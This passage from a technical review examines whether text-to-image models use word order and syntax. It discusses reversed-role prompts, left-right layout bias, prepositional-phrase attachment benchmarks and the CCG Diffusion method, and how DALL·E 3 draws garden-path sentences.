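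OpenAI's content filters forced changes to 25 of the 75 prompts, and some of the changes made the task easier. For example, "a monkey touching an iguana", one of the prompts DALL·E 2 did worst on, became "a monkey touching a teacup". The improvement is still credible because the main statistical comparison appears to use only the 50 unchanged prompts.

The researchers then swapped the subject and object in thirty prompts, five for each of six relations. Participants accepted significantly fewer pictures for the reversed prompts (t(29) = 3.668, p = 0.001). The drop was large for "on", "in" and "chasing" and almost absent for "near", "touching" and "helping". "Near" and "touching" are symmetric, so swapping the nouns doesn't change the meaning. "Helping" is not symmetric, but a picture of a robot helping a man can look much like one of a man helping a robot.

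The researchers sorted the worst pictures for reversed prompts by type of error, and nearly all showed either the wrong relation or the right relation with the roles swapped. The model rarely left out an animal or object, unlike DALL·E 2 when given passive sentences.

Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to how unlikely the reversed scenes are in the training data. They estimated this from the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to each prompt. Its correlation with participants' acceptance was only 0.09, which is statistically detectable but explains less than 1% of the variation. GPT-3's probabilities may be a poor guide to what training pictures show, since they also depend on how common the individual words are. Either way, this evidence for the frequency account is much weaker than the caption counts for Stable Diffusion.

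### Word order as a guide to layout

Several newer models respond strongly to word order, but sometimes in the wrong way. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with prompts that mention two things without saying where they are, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". The models tended to put whichever was mentioned first on the left. For Nano Banana, a Google model from 2025, about 90% of the usable pictures had the same left-right arrangement.

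The models tended to put the first-named item on the left even when that was wrong. A clock face has the 9 on the left and the 3 on the right whether the prompt says "3 and 9" or "9 and 3", so word order should have made no difference. For 400 pairs with a fixed layout of this kind, the models placed the items correctly in 80% to 94% of usable pictures when the prompt named the left-hand item first, but in only 14% to 28% when it named the right-hand item first. Nano Banana fell from 93.2% to 17.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-Image from 79.5% to 15.3%.

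These models clearly respond to word order, and Spingarn and colleagues found that image generators can often recover the context they need from just the words and their positions. But a habit of drawing the first-named figure on the left complicates tests of syntax. If a model draws a dog on the left for "the dog chases the man" and a man on the left for "the man chases the dog", the two pictures differ even if the dog does the chasing in both. A test therefore has to score who is chasing, not just how much the picture changed.

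Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing roles by having models edit pictures. A model might receive a picture of a cat on the left and a dog on the right, with the instruction "dog is sleeping and cat is jumping". Nano Banana gave each animal the correct action in 96.3% of usable pictures when the instruction named the animals in left-to-right order, and in 91.9% when it did not. Connecting a noun to its verb was therefore mostly reliable by early 2026, at least when the model did not have to create the scene.

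### Prompt length and the number of constraints

Long sentences might be harder simply because they are long. In *Imag-Eval* (August 2026), Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque separated length from what they call compositional load, which is the number of objects plus the number of constraints. They count a color, size or spatial constraint once for each object it applies to. "A cup is positioned to the left of a pig" has a load of three, from two objects and one spatial constraint. Describing the calm atmosphere around the pig lengthens the prompt without necessarily adding a constraint on where things go.

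They wrote 1,140 prompts, generated pictures with six models and had people annotate the results. In a regression that included both load and length, load had a standardized effect of −0.19 on spatial accuracy, while length had a nonsignificant effect of +0.03. Counting, size and color showed the same pattern, but for emotion, length mattered and load had no detectable effect.

Among prompts of similar length, accuracy still fell from the easy level to the hard one in most skills, although the average number of clauses and sentences barely changed (2.37 for easy prompts and 2.25 for hard ones). The models did worse when they had more things to keep track of, even when the grammar was no more complex. This cannot explain the failures on reversed sentences, however, because "the man chases the dog" and "the dog chases the man" have the same number of things to keep track of.

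On the prompts that combined every skill, spatial accuracy was 0.79 for Z-Image-Turbo, 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Flash, 0.69 for FLUX.1 dev, 0.59 for DALL·E 3, 0.34 for Stable Diffusion XL and below 0.01 for Stable Cascade. The annotators could see which model made each picture, and each model made only one picture per prompt, so small differences between models mean little.

### The newest models

Other benchmarks show equally large gains on relations. As of April 2026, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists these scores on the spatial-position part of GenEval, a standard benchmark from 2023: 0.22 for FLUX.1 dev, 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 0.76 for Qwen-Image and 0.85 for its own model. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used much denser prompts, with about fifteen relations each. In the February 2026 version of its results, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large satisfied 32.9%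 of the checks on these prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 76.9% and Nano Banana Pro 83.4%. A model could hardly satisfy that many relations while ignoring how the words fit together, although it would probably have drawn some of them anyway.

Image models still struggle with scenes that contradict expectations. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects deliberately hard prompts, some of which reverse common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it lost. In October 2026, Nano Banana Pro met every requirement on 27.8% of these counterfactual prompts and GPT-Image-2.5 on 23.0%. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, so part of the difficulty was working out what to draw. Because the benchmark's prompts are hard in many ways, a low score does not show that a model fails to use word order.

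High scores on GenOlympiad, Imag-Eval and the dense-relation test make it unlikely that the best 2026 models ignore word order. But these tests score each prompt by itself, so they don't measure the effect of reversing a sentence, which SemVarBench measured for the 2024 models. Anyone studying attachment in a new model still has to run the reversed sentences on it.

The evidence on the most famous reversal, a horse riding an astronaut, is only anecdotal. In 2025 Marcus, in *Image generation*, asked Google's Imagen 4 for this scene and got four failures out of four. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. However, the prompt also said that they all balance on top of each other, and after years of publicity a horse riding an astronaut may no longer be an unfamiliar scene.

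## Which scene do models draw when a prepositional phrase can attach in two places?

The 2022 study of DALL·E 2 had only two prompts of this kind, one about a boy in a car and one about a lion with binoculars, and eight pictures are too few to reveal a preference. Later studies used more prompts and found that many pictures fit both readings. Such pictures don't show which reading the model prefers, if either, and a study's results depend heavily on how the researchers count them.

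### The Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark

The main set of test prompts is based on LAVA (Language and Vision Ambiguities), a collection of filmed scenes by Berzak and colleagues. They generated its sentences from templates, and 48 of the 237 follow the template for prepositional phrases, as in "Sam approached the chair with a bag". Their program received a sentence and a video and had to pick the reading that the video showed. It was right 84% of the time on syntactic ambiguities, where guessing would be right about half the time.

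Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, adapted LAVA into a test for text-to-image models, the Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark (TAB). They kept the 112 sentences that suited still pictures and wrote 1,088 more. They also replaced LAVA's proper names with "the girl" and "the boy" so viewers could tell the people apart.

| Category | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 74 | The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate |
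| Verb phrase | 243 | The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake |
| Conjunction | 127 | The girl looks at the red butterfly and bird |
| Anaphora (what a pronoun refers to) | 21 | The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red |
| Ellipsis | 45 | The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat |
| Fairness (unstated gender, age or skin color) | 355 | An image of a doctor |
| Complex, combined and miscellaneous | 335 | Porcelain egg container |

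The fairness prompts are not strictly ambiguous, since "An image of a doctor" leaves the doctor's gender open just as "one of my sisters" leaves open which sister. TAB also has no category for LAVA's 35 sentences with one syntactic structure but two logical forms, such as "Claire and Bill moved a chair", where they may have moved the same chair or one each.

Each reading in TAB comes with a short description and a yes/no question. For "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", one question is whether the girl has the telescope and the other is whether the boy has it. A judge model answers each question about the picture, and a "yes" means that the picture fits that reading. Unlike LAVA's videos, a generated picture can get a "yes" to both questions or to neither.

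Mehrabi and colleagues also labeled each reading as commonsensical or not, but did not use these labels in their analysis. The labels could help separate the effects of syntax and plausibility, which the 2022 test with the lion and the binoculars could not do.

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) addressed ambiguity by asking the user what they meant. A language model writes a clarifying question, and the system adds the user's answer to the prompt, as in "The girl enters the room with flowers. The girl is holding the flowers." The published version of the study, *Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, reports that clarification improved the match between pictures and users' intentions by more than 11% on average. The tests used DALL·E 2 and DALL-E Mega, an open model.

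But for prepositional phrases, clarification made the results worse. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute this to the models' general trouble with prepositions. This explanation is incomplete, because the ambiguous sentence stays in the prompt after clarification, so trouble with its preposition should lower the scores both with and without clarification. The drop may also be partly noise, since people rated only 400 pictures across all the categories. Yamaki and colleagues later tested clarification on the same 74 prompts with two other models, adding TAB's own descriptions to the prompts, and scores rose by 4.7 to 7.0 points.

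### Do models prefer the same readings as people?

In *Visualizing Ambiguity*, Elsharif, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2025) compared how models draw ambiguous prompts with how people read them. They selected ten syntactically ambiguous prompts written by ChatGPT and asked ten people to choose between two readings of each. DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL then drew each prompt ten times, and the researchers sorted the 200 pictures by which reading they showed.

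Seven of the ten prompts contain a prepositional phrase that can attach in two places, and the attachment people preferred varied by prompt. In three of the seven, most people attached the phrase to the nearest noun. They took "a boy wearing a shirt with a dog" to mean that the shirt has a picture of a dog on it, and all ten people attached "with the red rose" to "the mat" in "the cat on the mat with the red rose". In the other four, most people attached the phrase farther back. Nine of the ten took "The man walked the street with the torch" to mean that the man had the torch, presumably because people carry torches.

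Some of the majorities were narrow. For "The police arrested the man with a gun", six people thought the police had the gun and four thought the man did. Ten people choosing at random would split 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time, so the "human" reading of that prompt is close to arbitrary.

The pictures divided as follows:

| Model | Reading most people chose | Other reading | Both readings |
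|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 32% | 23% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 20% | 34% | 46% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for DALL·E 3's matching pictures: 40 in the text and 32% in the table. Depending on which is correct, 73% or 58% of the DALL·E 3 pictures that showed only one reading matched the reading most people chose. For Stable Diffusion XL, the figure was 37%, so those pictures more often showed the other reading. Ten prompts are too few to conclude much about either model, especially since pictures of the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

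The last column shows that nearly half of the pictures depicted both readings, although the people in the survey had to pick one reading. Some of these pictures may have been failures, because there was no category for pictures that fit neither reading.

DALL·E 3 can usually draw each scene when the sentence is clear. In *LaViSA*, Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino (2026) had it draw prepositional-phrase sentences they had already disambiguated. People matched 92.5% of the pictures to the intended reading, though "both" and "neither" were not available as answers.

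The models also sometimes interpreted the same prompt differently from one picture to the next. DALL·E 3 drew more than one interpretation for four of the ten prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL did so for five. Elsharif and colleagues told ChatGPT, which passes prompts on to DALL·E 3, not to rewrite them, so the variation probably came from the random noise each picture starts from.

### Fixing the attachment through the word "with"

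Yamaki and colleagues asked whether a model will draw a particular reading when given the syntactic information it normally lacks. Their method, CCG Diffusion (October 2026), does not require retraining the model. The user supplies the prompt and chooses an attachment, a parser works out the corresponding structure, and the system uses that structure to rewrite the prompt and guide the image generator.

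The parser uses combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), in which every word has a category that specifies what it combines with and what the result is. The basic categories include `NP` for a noun phrase and `S` for a sentence. A word or phrase of category `X/Y` forms an `X` by combining with a `Y` on its right, and one of category `X\Y` does so with a `Y` on its left. A verb phrase such as "looks at the girl" has the category `S\NP` because it combines with a subject noun phrase on its left to form a sentence.

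The two readings of "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope" require different categories for "with". If the girl has the telescope, the category is `(NP\NP)/NP`:

1. "With" combines with "a telescope" on its right. The result, `NP\NP`, needs a noun phrase on its left.
2. It combines with "the girl" to form a larger noun phrase, "the girl with a telescope".
3. "Looks at" combines with that noun phrase to form a verb phrase.
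4. The verb phrase combines with "the boy" to form a sentence.

If the boy has the telescope, the category is `((S\NP)\(S\NP))/NP`:

1. "Looks at" combines with "the girl" to form a verb phrase, `S\NP`.
2. "With" combines with "a telescope". The result, `(S\NP)\(S\NP)`, needs a verb phrase on its left.
3. It combines with "looks at the girl" to form a larger verb phrase.
4. The larger verb phrase combines with "the boy" to form a sentence.

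A CCG parser normally predicts the category of every word. Yamaki and colleagues fix the category of the preposition and let the parser predict the rest. The first category prevents "with a telescope" from modifying a verb phrase, and the second prevents it from modifying a noun phrase, so fixing the category of one word determines the attachment. In most other grammars, "with" has the same label under both readings, so a researcher would have to constrain the shape of the tree instead.

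Fixing one category resolves the ambiguity in sentences as simple as this one, but not in every sentence. In "I saw the painting of the tree with the magnifying glass", one of the prompts in Elsharif's study, the magnifying glass could still go with either the tree or the painting under the noun-phrase category. Yamaki and colleagues acknowledge a limitation with "old men and women", whose readings can differ in how the phrases combine even when every word keeps its category.

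### Rewriting the prompt and guiding attention

Once the parser has the intended structure, CCG Diffusion replaces the ambiguous prompt with a paraphrase that has only one reading. If the phrase belongs to the noun, the paraphrase has the form "It is [noun phrase] [prepositional phrase] that [the rest]". If it belongs to the verb phrase, the prepositional phrase moves to the front. The text encoder therefore receives one of these sentences:

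- It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at.
- With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl.

The two sentences have the same nouns and the same verb. The first adds "it is" and "that", but neither has a word like "has" or "uses" that would state who holds the telescope, so they are nearly a minimal pair for syntax.

The second part of the method acts on the image generator. As the generator removes noise, its attention calculation gives each word a map of how strongly it affects each part of the picture. CCG Diffusion assigns the telescope and the person who should have it to one half of the picture, and the other person to the other half. For each of these words it then computes the share of attention that falls in the assigned half:

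share(w) = Σᵢ M(i)·A_w(i) / Σᵢ A_w(i)

A_w(i) is the attention for word w at position i, and M(i) is close to 1 in the assigned half and close to 0 in the other, changing smoothly near the middle. The penalty L is the average of −log share(w) over the words. The term for "telescope" is about 0.11 if 90% of the word's attention is in the girl's half, and about 1.20 if only 30% is there.

Before a denoising step, the system shifts the noisy picture x in the direction that reduces the penalty:

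x_shifted = x − η·∇L

The number η sets the size of the shift. The full penalty also has other terms, mostly from an earlier method called Predicated Diffusion, which penalizes, for example, pictures that leave out an object named in the prompt. The guidance can move the telescope to the girl's side of the picture, but it doesn't directly make her hold it.

### The scores for Stable Diffusion and Sana

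Yamaki and colleagues tested the method on TAB's 74 prepositional-phrase prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 (from 2022) and a small version of the newer model Sana. Each prompt has two readings, and they used five random seeds (settings of the starting noise) for each reading, for 740 trials per method and model. Two judge models, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, answered TAB's yes/no questions about the pictures.

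They compared CCG Diffusion with four alternatives: the unmodified model, Predicated Diffusion, the unmodified model with TAB's description of the intended reading added to the prompt, and Predicated Diffusion with the same description added. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers. The κ columns show how much the two judges agreed beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Stable Diffusion: GPT-6 | Stable Diffusion: Qwen3.8 | κ | Sana: GPT-6 | Sana: Qwen3.8 | κ |
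|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.0 | 55.3 | 0.62 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 0.79 |
| Predicated Diffusion | 66.9 | 62.2 | 0.61 | 66.4 | 60.1 | 0.79 |
| Clarification added | 70.0 | 60.0 | 0.58 | 70.9 | 67.7 | 0.80 |
| Clarification and Predicated Diffusion | 67.2 | 63.5 | 0.72 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 0.79 |
| CCG Diffusion | 75.3 | 70.9 | 0.72 | 82.7 | 78.6 | 0.78 |

CCG Diffusion scored significantly higher than every alternative, for both models and with both judges. GPT-6 Astra gave more "yes" answers than Qwen3.8 in every row, and the two judges ranked the middle rows for Stable Diffusion differently. The overall advantage of CCG Diffusion is therefore more reliable than any single percentage or the small differences between the other methods.

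Explicitly stating in the prompt who has the telescope helped less than the full CCG method. Yamaki and colleagues suggest this is because the ambiguous sentence remains in the prompt, so the text encoder still has to reconcile it with the added statement. CCG Diffusion also uses stronger guidance than Predicated Diffusion, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

### One picture and two questions

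Unmodified Stable Diffusion receives no information about which reading the user wants, so Yamaki and colleagues generated only one picture per prompt and seed, 370 in all, and scored each picture against both questions. The 63.0% in the first row therefore does not mean that the model misparsed 37% of the prompts.

A picture that shows exactly one reading gets one "yes" and one "no", or 50%. A picture that shows both gets 100%, and a picture that shows neither gets 0%. Let *one*, *both* and *neither* be the shares of pictures of each kind. Then:

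yes rate = (*one* + 2·*both*) / 2

Because the three shares add up to 1, *one* equals 1 − *both* − *neither*. Substituting this and rearranging gives:

*both* = 2·(yes rate) − 1 + *neither*

With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, at least 26% of Stable Diffusion's pictures (2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26), about 96 of the 370, fit both readings. The exact share is 26% plus the share that fit neither reading, so if 15% fit neither, 41% would fit both. The same calculation gives a minimum of 28.2% for Sana. With Qwen3.8 as the judge, the minimums are 10.6% for Stable Diffusion and 21.4% for Sana.

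These minimums are consistent with the pictures Elsharif and colleagues sorted by hand. If 45% of DALL·E 3's pictures showed both readings and the rest showed only one, its yes rate on this kind of test would be 72.5%.

The true share is even higher because some of TAB's prompts have two readings that can't both be true. For "The girl enters the room with a grey bag", the readings are that the girl is holding a grey bag and that she is not. A consistent judge asked about each reading must answer "yes" to exactly one, even for a picture with no bag in it, so the unmodified model always scores 50% on such prompts. Pictures that fit both readings can therefore come only from the other prompts, where they must make up more than 26%.

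The baseline figure is the chance that users get the reading they want, if they are equally likely to want either. It doesn't measure parsing failure, because a model that worked out both structures, chose one and drew it perfectly would score 50%, while a model that drew every person with a telescope would score 100%.

CCG Diffusion's own scores have a related problem. The system makes a separate picture for each reading, but the judge answers only the question about the intended reading. A picture in which the boy and the girl both have telescopes would count as a success. Yamaki and colleagues show pairs of pictures in which a different person has the bag or the microphone in each picture, but the scores don't measure how often this happens. Part of the improvement could come from drawing the object more clearly or more often. Asking both questions about every picture would settle this,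 but would require twice as many judgments.

The scores also don't show which attachment the models prefer, because Yamaki and colleagues don't report noun attachment and verb attachment separately. In their illustration, the unmodified Sana drew the boy as the one with the telescope, but the illustration covers only one prompt.

### What happens without the paraphrase

The most informative result comes from switching off parts of the method. Yamaki and colleagues removed the paraphrase, the penalty that assigns people and objects to halves of the picture, or both, and measured the change in the yes rate with GPT-6 Astra as the judge:

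| Part removed | Stable Diffusion | Sana |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −4.1 (not significant) | −18.0 (significant) |
| Assignment to halves | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Both | −7.4 (significant) | −17.7 (significant) |

Without the paraphrase, Sana's score falls from 82.7% to 64.7%, almost the same as the unmodified model's 64.1%. Nearly all of Sana's improvement therefore depends on the paraphrase, even though the guidance still has the correct structure and still pushes the telescope toward the right person. Stable Diffusion keeps most of its improvement without the paraphrase, scoring 71.2%.

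The paraphrases mainly change word order and structure. A text encoder that registered only which words occur would produce almost the same vectors for the two telescope paraphrases, so the paraphrases could do little to put the telescope with the right person. Sana's large drop is therefore good evidence that its pictures depend on how the words fit together. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is much weaker, although its nonsignificant drop of 4.1 points on 74 prompts doesn't show that the paraphrase had no effect.

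Yamaki and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two drops differ from each other, and a significant result for one model and a nonsignificant result for the other would not establish that they do. But the gap between the drops is 13.9 points, and a drop of only 7.4 points was significant for Stable Diffusion, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to say whether Sana uses the attachment or some simpler feature of the word order. In both paraphrases, the first person named should have the telescope. A model that always gave the telescope to that person would draw both correctly without working out what "with a telescope" modifies. It would also give the telescope to the boy in the original sentence, as Sana did in the illustration. Testing Sana on "the boy who has a telescope looks at the girl" and "the boy looks at the girl who has a telescope" could rule this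 out, because the boy comes first in both but has the telescope only in the first.

Moving "with a telescope" to the front, or putting it inside "It is ... that", might raise the yes rate just by making the telescope more prominent and so more likely to appear, even if it went to the wrong person as often as before. A researcher could test this by giving the model the paraphrase for one reading and asking the question for the other reading. If the paraphrase controls who has the telescope, the yes rate should fall well below that of the ambiguous prompt.

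Yamaki and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, a model trained to match captions with pictures, while Sana uses the language model Gemma 2. The two systems also have different image generators, so this comparison alone can't show that the encoder is responsible.

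## What do models draw for reduced relatives and garden-path sentences?

"The boy saw the girl using a magnifying glass" is ambiguous in the same way as the telescope sentence, but with a verb phrase in place of the prepositional phrase. Other sentences are ambiguous partway through but have only one possible structure by the last word. A picture that shows the "wrong" scene is a mistake for these sentences, whereas for the magnifying glass sentence it may reflect a harmless preference.

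### Lasting and temporary ambiguity

The magnifying-glass sentence allows these bracketings:

- [the boy]  [using a magnifying glass]]. The boy looks at the girl through the glass.
- [the boy] [saw [[the girl] [using a magnifying glass]]]. The phrase is a reduced relative, short for "who was using a magnifying glass", and the girl has the glass.

Nothing in the sentence rules out either reading, so the ambiguity lasts. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is different:

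- [the horse] [raced past the barn] ... fell. The horse does the racing, and "fell" has no place in the structure.
- [[the horse] [raced past the barn]] [fell]. Someone raced the horse past the barn, and the horse fell.

In "The horse raced past the barn fell", "raced" could be the main verb or the start of a reduced relative clause until the reader gets past "barn". According to *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), readers prefer to take "raced" as the main verb, then slow down at "fell" because they have to abandon that analysis. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. The usual control is "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", which doesn't mislead readers.

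Some garden-path sentences don't contain a reduced relative. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first think the man hunted the deer, then find that "ran" needs "the deer" as its subject. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) points out that a comma after "hunted" rules out the wrong structure immediately.

### Reduced relatives that stay ambiguous

In all three usable pictures from DALL·E 2 in 2022, the girl had the magnifying glass. Even many more such pictures wouldn't prove that a model had parsed the phrase as a reduced relative, because "saw" can also take a whole event as its object, as in "saw it happen". The picture would look the same if the boy saw the event of the girl using a magnifying glass.

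The Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark has better sentences for this purpose, such as "The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake". A girl can't hit an event, so if the boy has the cake, "holding a birthday cake" must describe him. But Mehrabi and colleagues treated each reading in turn as the one the user intended and measured how often the pictures matched it, which doesn't show which reading the models draw more often.

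DALL·E 3 can draw both scenes when the prompt spells out the intended reading. Lee and colleagues had it draw the separate readings of 100 sentences of this type, and people matched 96.5% of the pictures to the intended reading. They did not prompt it with the ambiguous sentences alone, which would be necessary to test which reading it draws more often. Scoring such a test should be feasible, since the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right reading for 97% of the same pictures. No published study appears to have counted how often newer models draw each reading of sentences like the one with the cake.

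### The horse, the barn and the boats

In late 2023, a linguist informally tried some textbook sentences on image models, mostly Stable Diffusion XL, and looked at the first one or two pictures for each. For "the horse raced past the barn fell", the model drew a galloping horse with a barn behind it and nothing falling. For "the old man the boats", in which "man" is a verb and old people crew the boats, it drew an old man and some boats.

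The model did no better with "the woman saw the man with the binoculars". The woman had the binoculars in both pictures. One picture had no man, and in the other he stood behind her, where she could hardly see him. When the linguist swapped "man" and "woman", the model drew a woman with three hands holding the binoculars, again with no man.

Another prompt, "Mary gave the child the dog bit a bandaid", contained a relative clause without "that". It means that Mary gave a bandaid to the child that the dog bit. The picture showed a child and a dog but no bandaid. With other names in place of "Mary", the model drew one person and a dog, sometimes with the person giving the bandaid to the dog.

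The linguist concluded that the model did little more than pick out the nouns and draw them in their most common, stereotyped senses, with no sign of parsing. The pictures fit that description, but there are far too few of them to establish it. If the model gave the binoculars to the man or the woman at random, all three pictures would show the same person with them a quarter of the time. The test also lacked unambiguous controls for the garden-path sentences. If the model also left out the fall for "the horse that was raced past the barn fell", the problem would be with drawing falls, or with prompts that mention several things, rather than with garden paths.

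"The horse raced past the barn fell" is a poor test of text-to-image models, even with a control. The two structures differ in whether the horse raced or someone raced it, and a picture of a horse galloping under a rider fits both. That leaves only the fall to check, and a model that ignored syntax could still draw a falling horse next to a barn because the prompt contains the words "horse", "barn" and "fell".

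### While the man hunted the deer

The only sizable picture test of garden-path sentences comes from Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*. They wanted to know what makes the "while" sentences hard, and whether the same things make them hard for language models. They compared three possible causes:

- **Syntax.** The reader has to undo a first analysis. Reordering the clauses avoids this, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted".
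- **Plausibility.** Men do hunt deer. Replacing "deer" with "child" makes the wrong analysis implausible.
- **The verb.** "Hunted" leaves the reader wondering what the man hunted. "Washed" doesn't, because "the boy washed" normally means that he washed himself.

The materials contain 228 sentences, in 45 sets of four with verbs like "hunted" and 24 pairs with verbs like "washed". Each person saw one sentence, a word at a time at half a second per word, then had five seconds to answer a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" The researchers counted "no" as correct. Ten people answered each question.

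People correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37.0% of the questions about hunting, washing and so on. The language models had similar difficulties. The best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%.

The researchers then gave the sentences to DALL·E 3 and sorted the pictures by hand into four classes:

- **Correctly understood.** A man is hunting and a deer is running, but he isn't hunting the deer.
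- **Partial misunderstanding.** The man is hunting the deer, and the deer is running.
- **Complete misunderstanding.** The deer isn't running.
- **Not applicable.** The man or the deer is missing.

The paper reports proportions for the first two classes, which are consistent with one picture per sentence. The table converts these proportions to counts and groups the other two classes as "other". It also gives people's share of correct answers and the language model GPT-4's scores on the same sentences.

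| Sentence type | Version | People | GPT-4 | Pictures: correct | Pictures: partial misunderstanding | Pictures: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hunted", plausible noun (deer) | Garden path | 13.3% | 8.7% | 3 of 45 | 36 | 6 |
| | Reordered | 19.8% | 15.7% | 6 of 45 | 34 | 5 |
| "Hunted", implausible noun (child) | Garden path | 48.0% | 62.0% | 17 of 45 | 18 | 10 |
| | Reordered | 56.0% | 82.7% | 28 of 45 | 8 | 9 |
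| "Washed" (dog) | Garden path | 30.4% | 22.3% | 3 of 24 | 18 | 3 |
| | Reordered | 63.7% | 82.5% | 13 of 24 | 5 | 6 |

Partial misunderstandings were less common in the reordered sentences and in those with implausible nouns, and the gap between the two versions was widest for verbs like "washed". Amouyal and colleagues saw the same trends in the answers to the comprehension questions and took the pictures as further support for those results.

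The findings apply only to DALL·E 3, because the researchers dropped three other image models whose results were too poor to interpret. They also had only one picture per sentence, so chance could have strongly affected the results. And since a language model normally rewrites DALL·E 3's prompts, the rewriting may have introduced some of the misreadings.

### Structure or plausibility?

For "hunted" with a plausible noun, reordering the clauses made almost no difference, with 36 partial misunderstandings against 34. Most of these pictures aren't really mistakes, because a man who is hunting while a deer runs into the woods may well be hunting that deer. The researchers acknowledge that the accurate answer to their question is "not necessarily". Even for the reordered sentence, which has no garden path, people said he was hunting the deer, or ran out of time, in about 80% of cases. An illustrator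 has even more reason to draw him hunting the deer, since he needs something to hunt and the prompt mentions nothing else.

Another task in the study helps to separate this kind of inference from misparsing. Language models had to split each sentence into two, such as "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all of them split over 90% of the reordered sentences correctly, including those with plausible nouns. They evidently didn't parse "deer" as the grammatical object of "hunted" in this task, even though many of them answered that the man hunted the deer. A picture of the man hunting the deer can't show whether a model misparsed the sentence or made this inference.

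Among the reordered sentences, partial misunderstandings fell from 34 of 45 to 8 when the noun was implausible. The grammar was the same, so the difference must come from the nouns. DALL·E 3 seems to have connected the verb with whichever noun made a sensible scene.

But plausibility can't explain everything. With implausible nouns, DALL·E 3 still drew the misreading for 18 of the 45 garden-path sentences, compared with 8 of the reordered ones. These sentences include "While the maid dusted the cow tipped over" and "While the clown juggled the cats fell on the ground", and few training pictures can show a maid dusting a cow. Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small samples) gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this difference, so it could be luck. The evidence is much stronger for verbs like "washed", where DALL·E 3 drew the misreading for 18 of 24 garden-path sentences and 5 of 24 reordered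 ones (p < 0.001). Those sentences are also the best test because the misreading really is wrong. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" means that the boy washed himself.

The two versions of each sentence contain the same words, so the gap between them shows that DALL·E 3 was using word order. The versions also have the same meaning, so a model that worked out the complete structure would have drawn the same scenes for both. The pictures suggest that DALL·E 3 worked out only part of it. In "washed the dog barked", the dog comes right after "washed", while in the reordered sentence "washed" is the last word. A model that treats the noun after a verb as its object would draw the dog being washed in the first case but have no reason to in the second. That rule works for most English sentences, but here it leaves "barked" without a subject.

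A comma would make the test stricter. "While the boy washed, the dog barked loudly" has the same words in the same order, but the comma marks where the first clause ends. If DALL·E 3 still drew the boy washing the dog, it would be relying on the fact that "the dog" follows "washed". If the misreading mostly disappeared, the model would be using the clause boundary. The picture test did not include this version.

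People misread these sentences too, correctly answering 30.4% of the questions about garden-path sentences with verbs like "washed" and 63.7% for the reordered ones. Nobody concludes from this that people don't build meaning from syntax, so DALL·E 3's errors on garden paths are weaker evidence against compositionality than errors on plain sentences would be. But the model's errors may have different causes from people's. People saw the words one at a time and couldn't look back, whereas a text-to-image model has the whole prompt before it starts drawing. As the researchers note about language models, there is no obvious reason for such a system to get stuck on a first analysis.

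*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) reports that a garden-path sentence makes a language model more likely to treat a noun as an object in later text. The effect is about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really is an object. Some text encoders, such as Sana's, are language models. If the abandoned analysis also persists in their vectors, the image generator could receive traces of "washed the dog" along with the correct structure. No one appears to have tested this with pictures.

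### Reduced relatives in text

None of the "while" sentences contains a reduced relative, so the DALL·E 3 pictures provide little evidence about sentences like the one with the horse. A follow-up study by the same researchers, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), did include reduced relatives, but only as text. People and language models read sentences such as "The chef hired last month worked overtime" and answered questions such as "Did the chef hire someone?"

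People interpreted reduced relatives correctly 41.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing but better than they did on the study's other three types of garden-path sentence. GPT-5 scored 65% at its low reasoning setting and 94% at its high setting, while OpenAI's o3 scored 95% even at its low setting. Some language models could therefore interpret reduced relatives well by 2025, at least when they could reason about them. This doesn't show that an image model can, because its text encoder produces vectors without reasoning about the sentence first.

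Many sentences that work in text tests don't work in picture tests, because it is hard to draw, for example, a chef whom someone hired last month. A picture test needs a reduced relative that visibly changes who does what, such as "The boy tossed a ball laughed". On the correct reading, someone else throws the ball to the boy, but it is tempting to read the sentence as saying that he throws it himself. Prompting the model with the unambiguous versions, "The boy who was tossed a ball laughed" and "The boy who tossed a ball laughed", would show whether it can draw each scene.

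## Do models draw what "each", "everyone" and "no one" mean?

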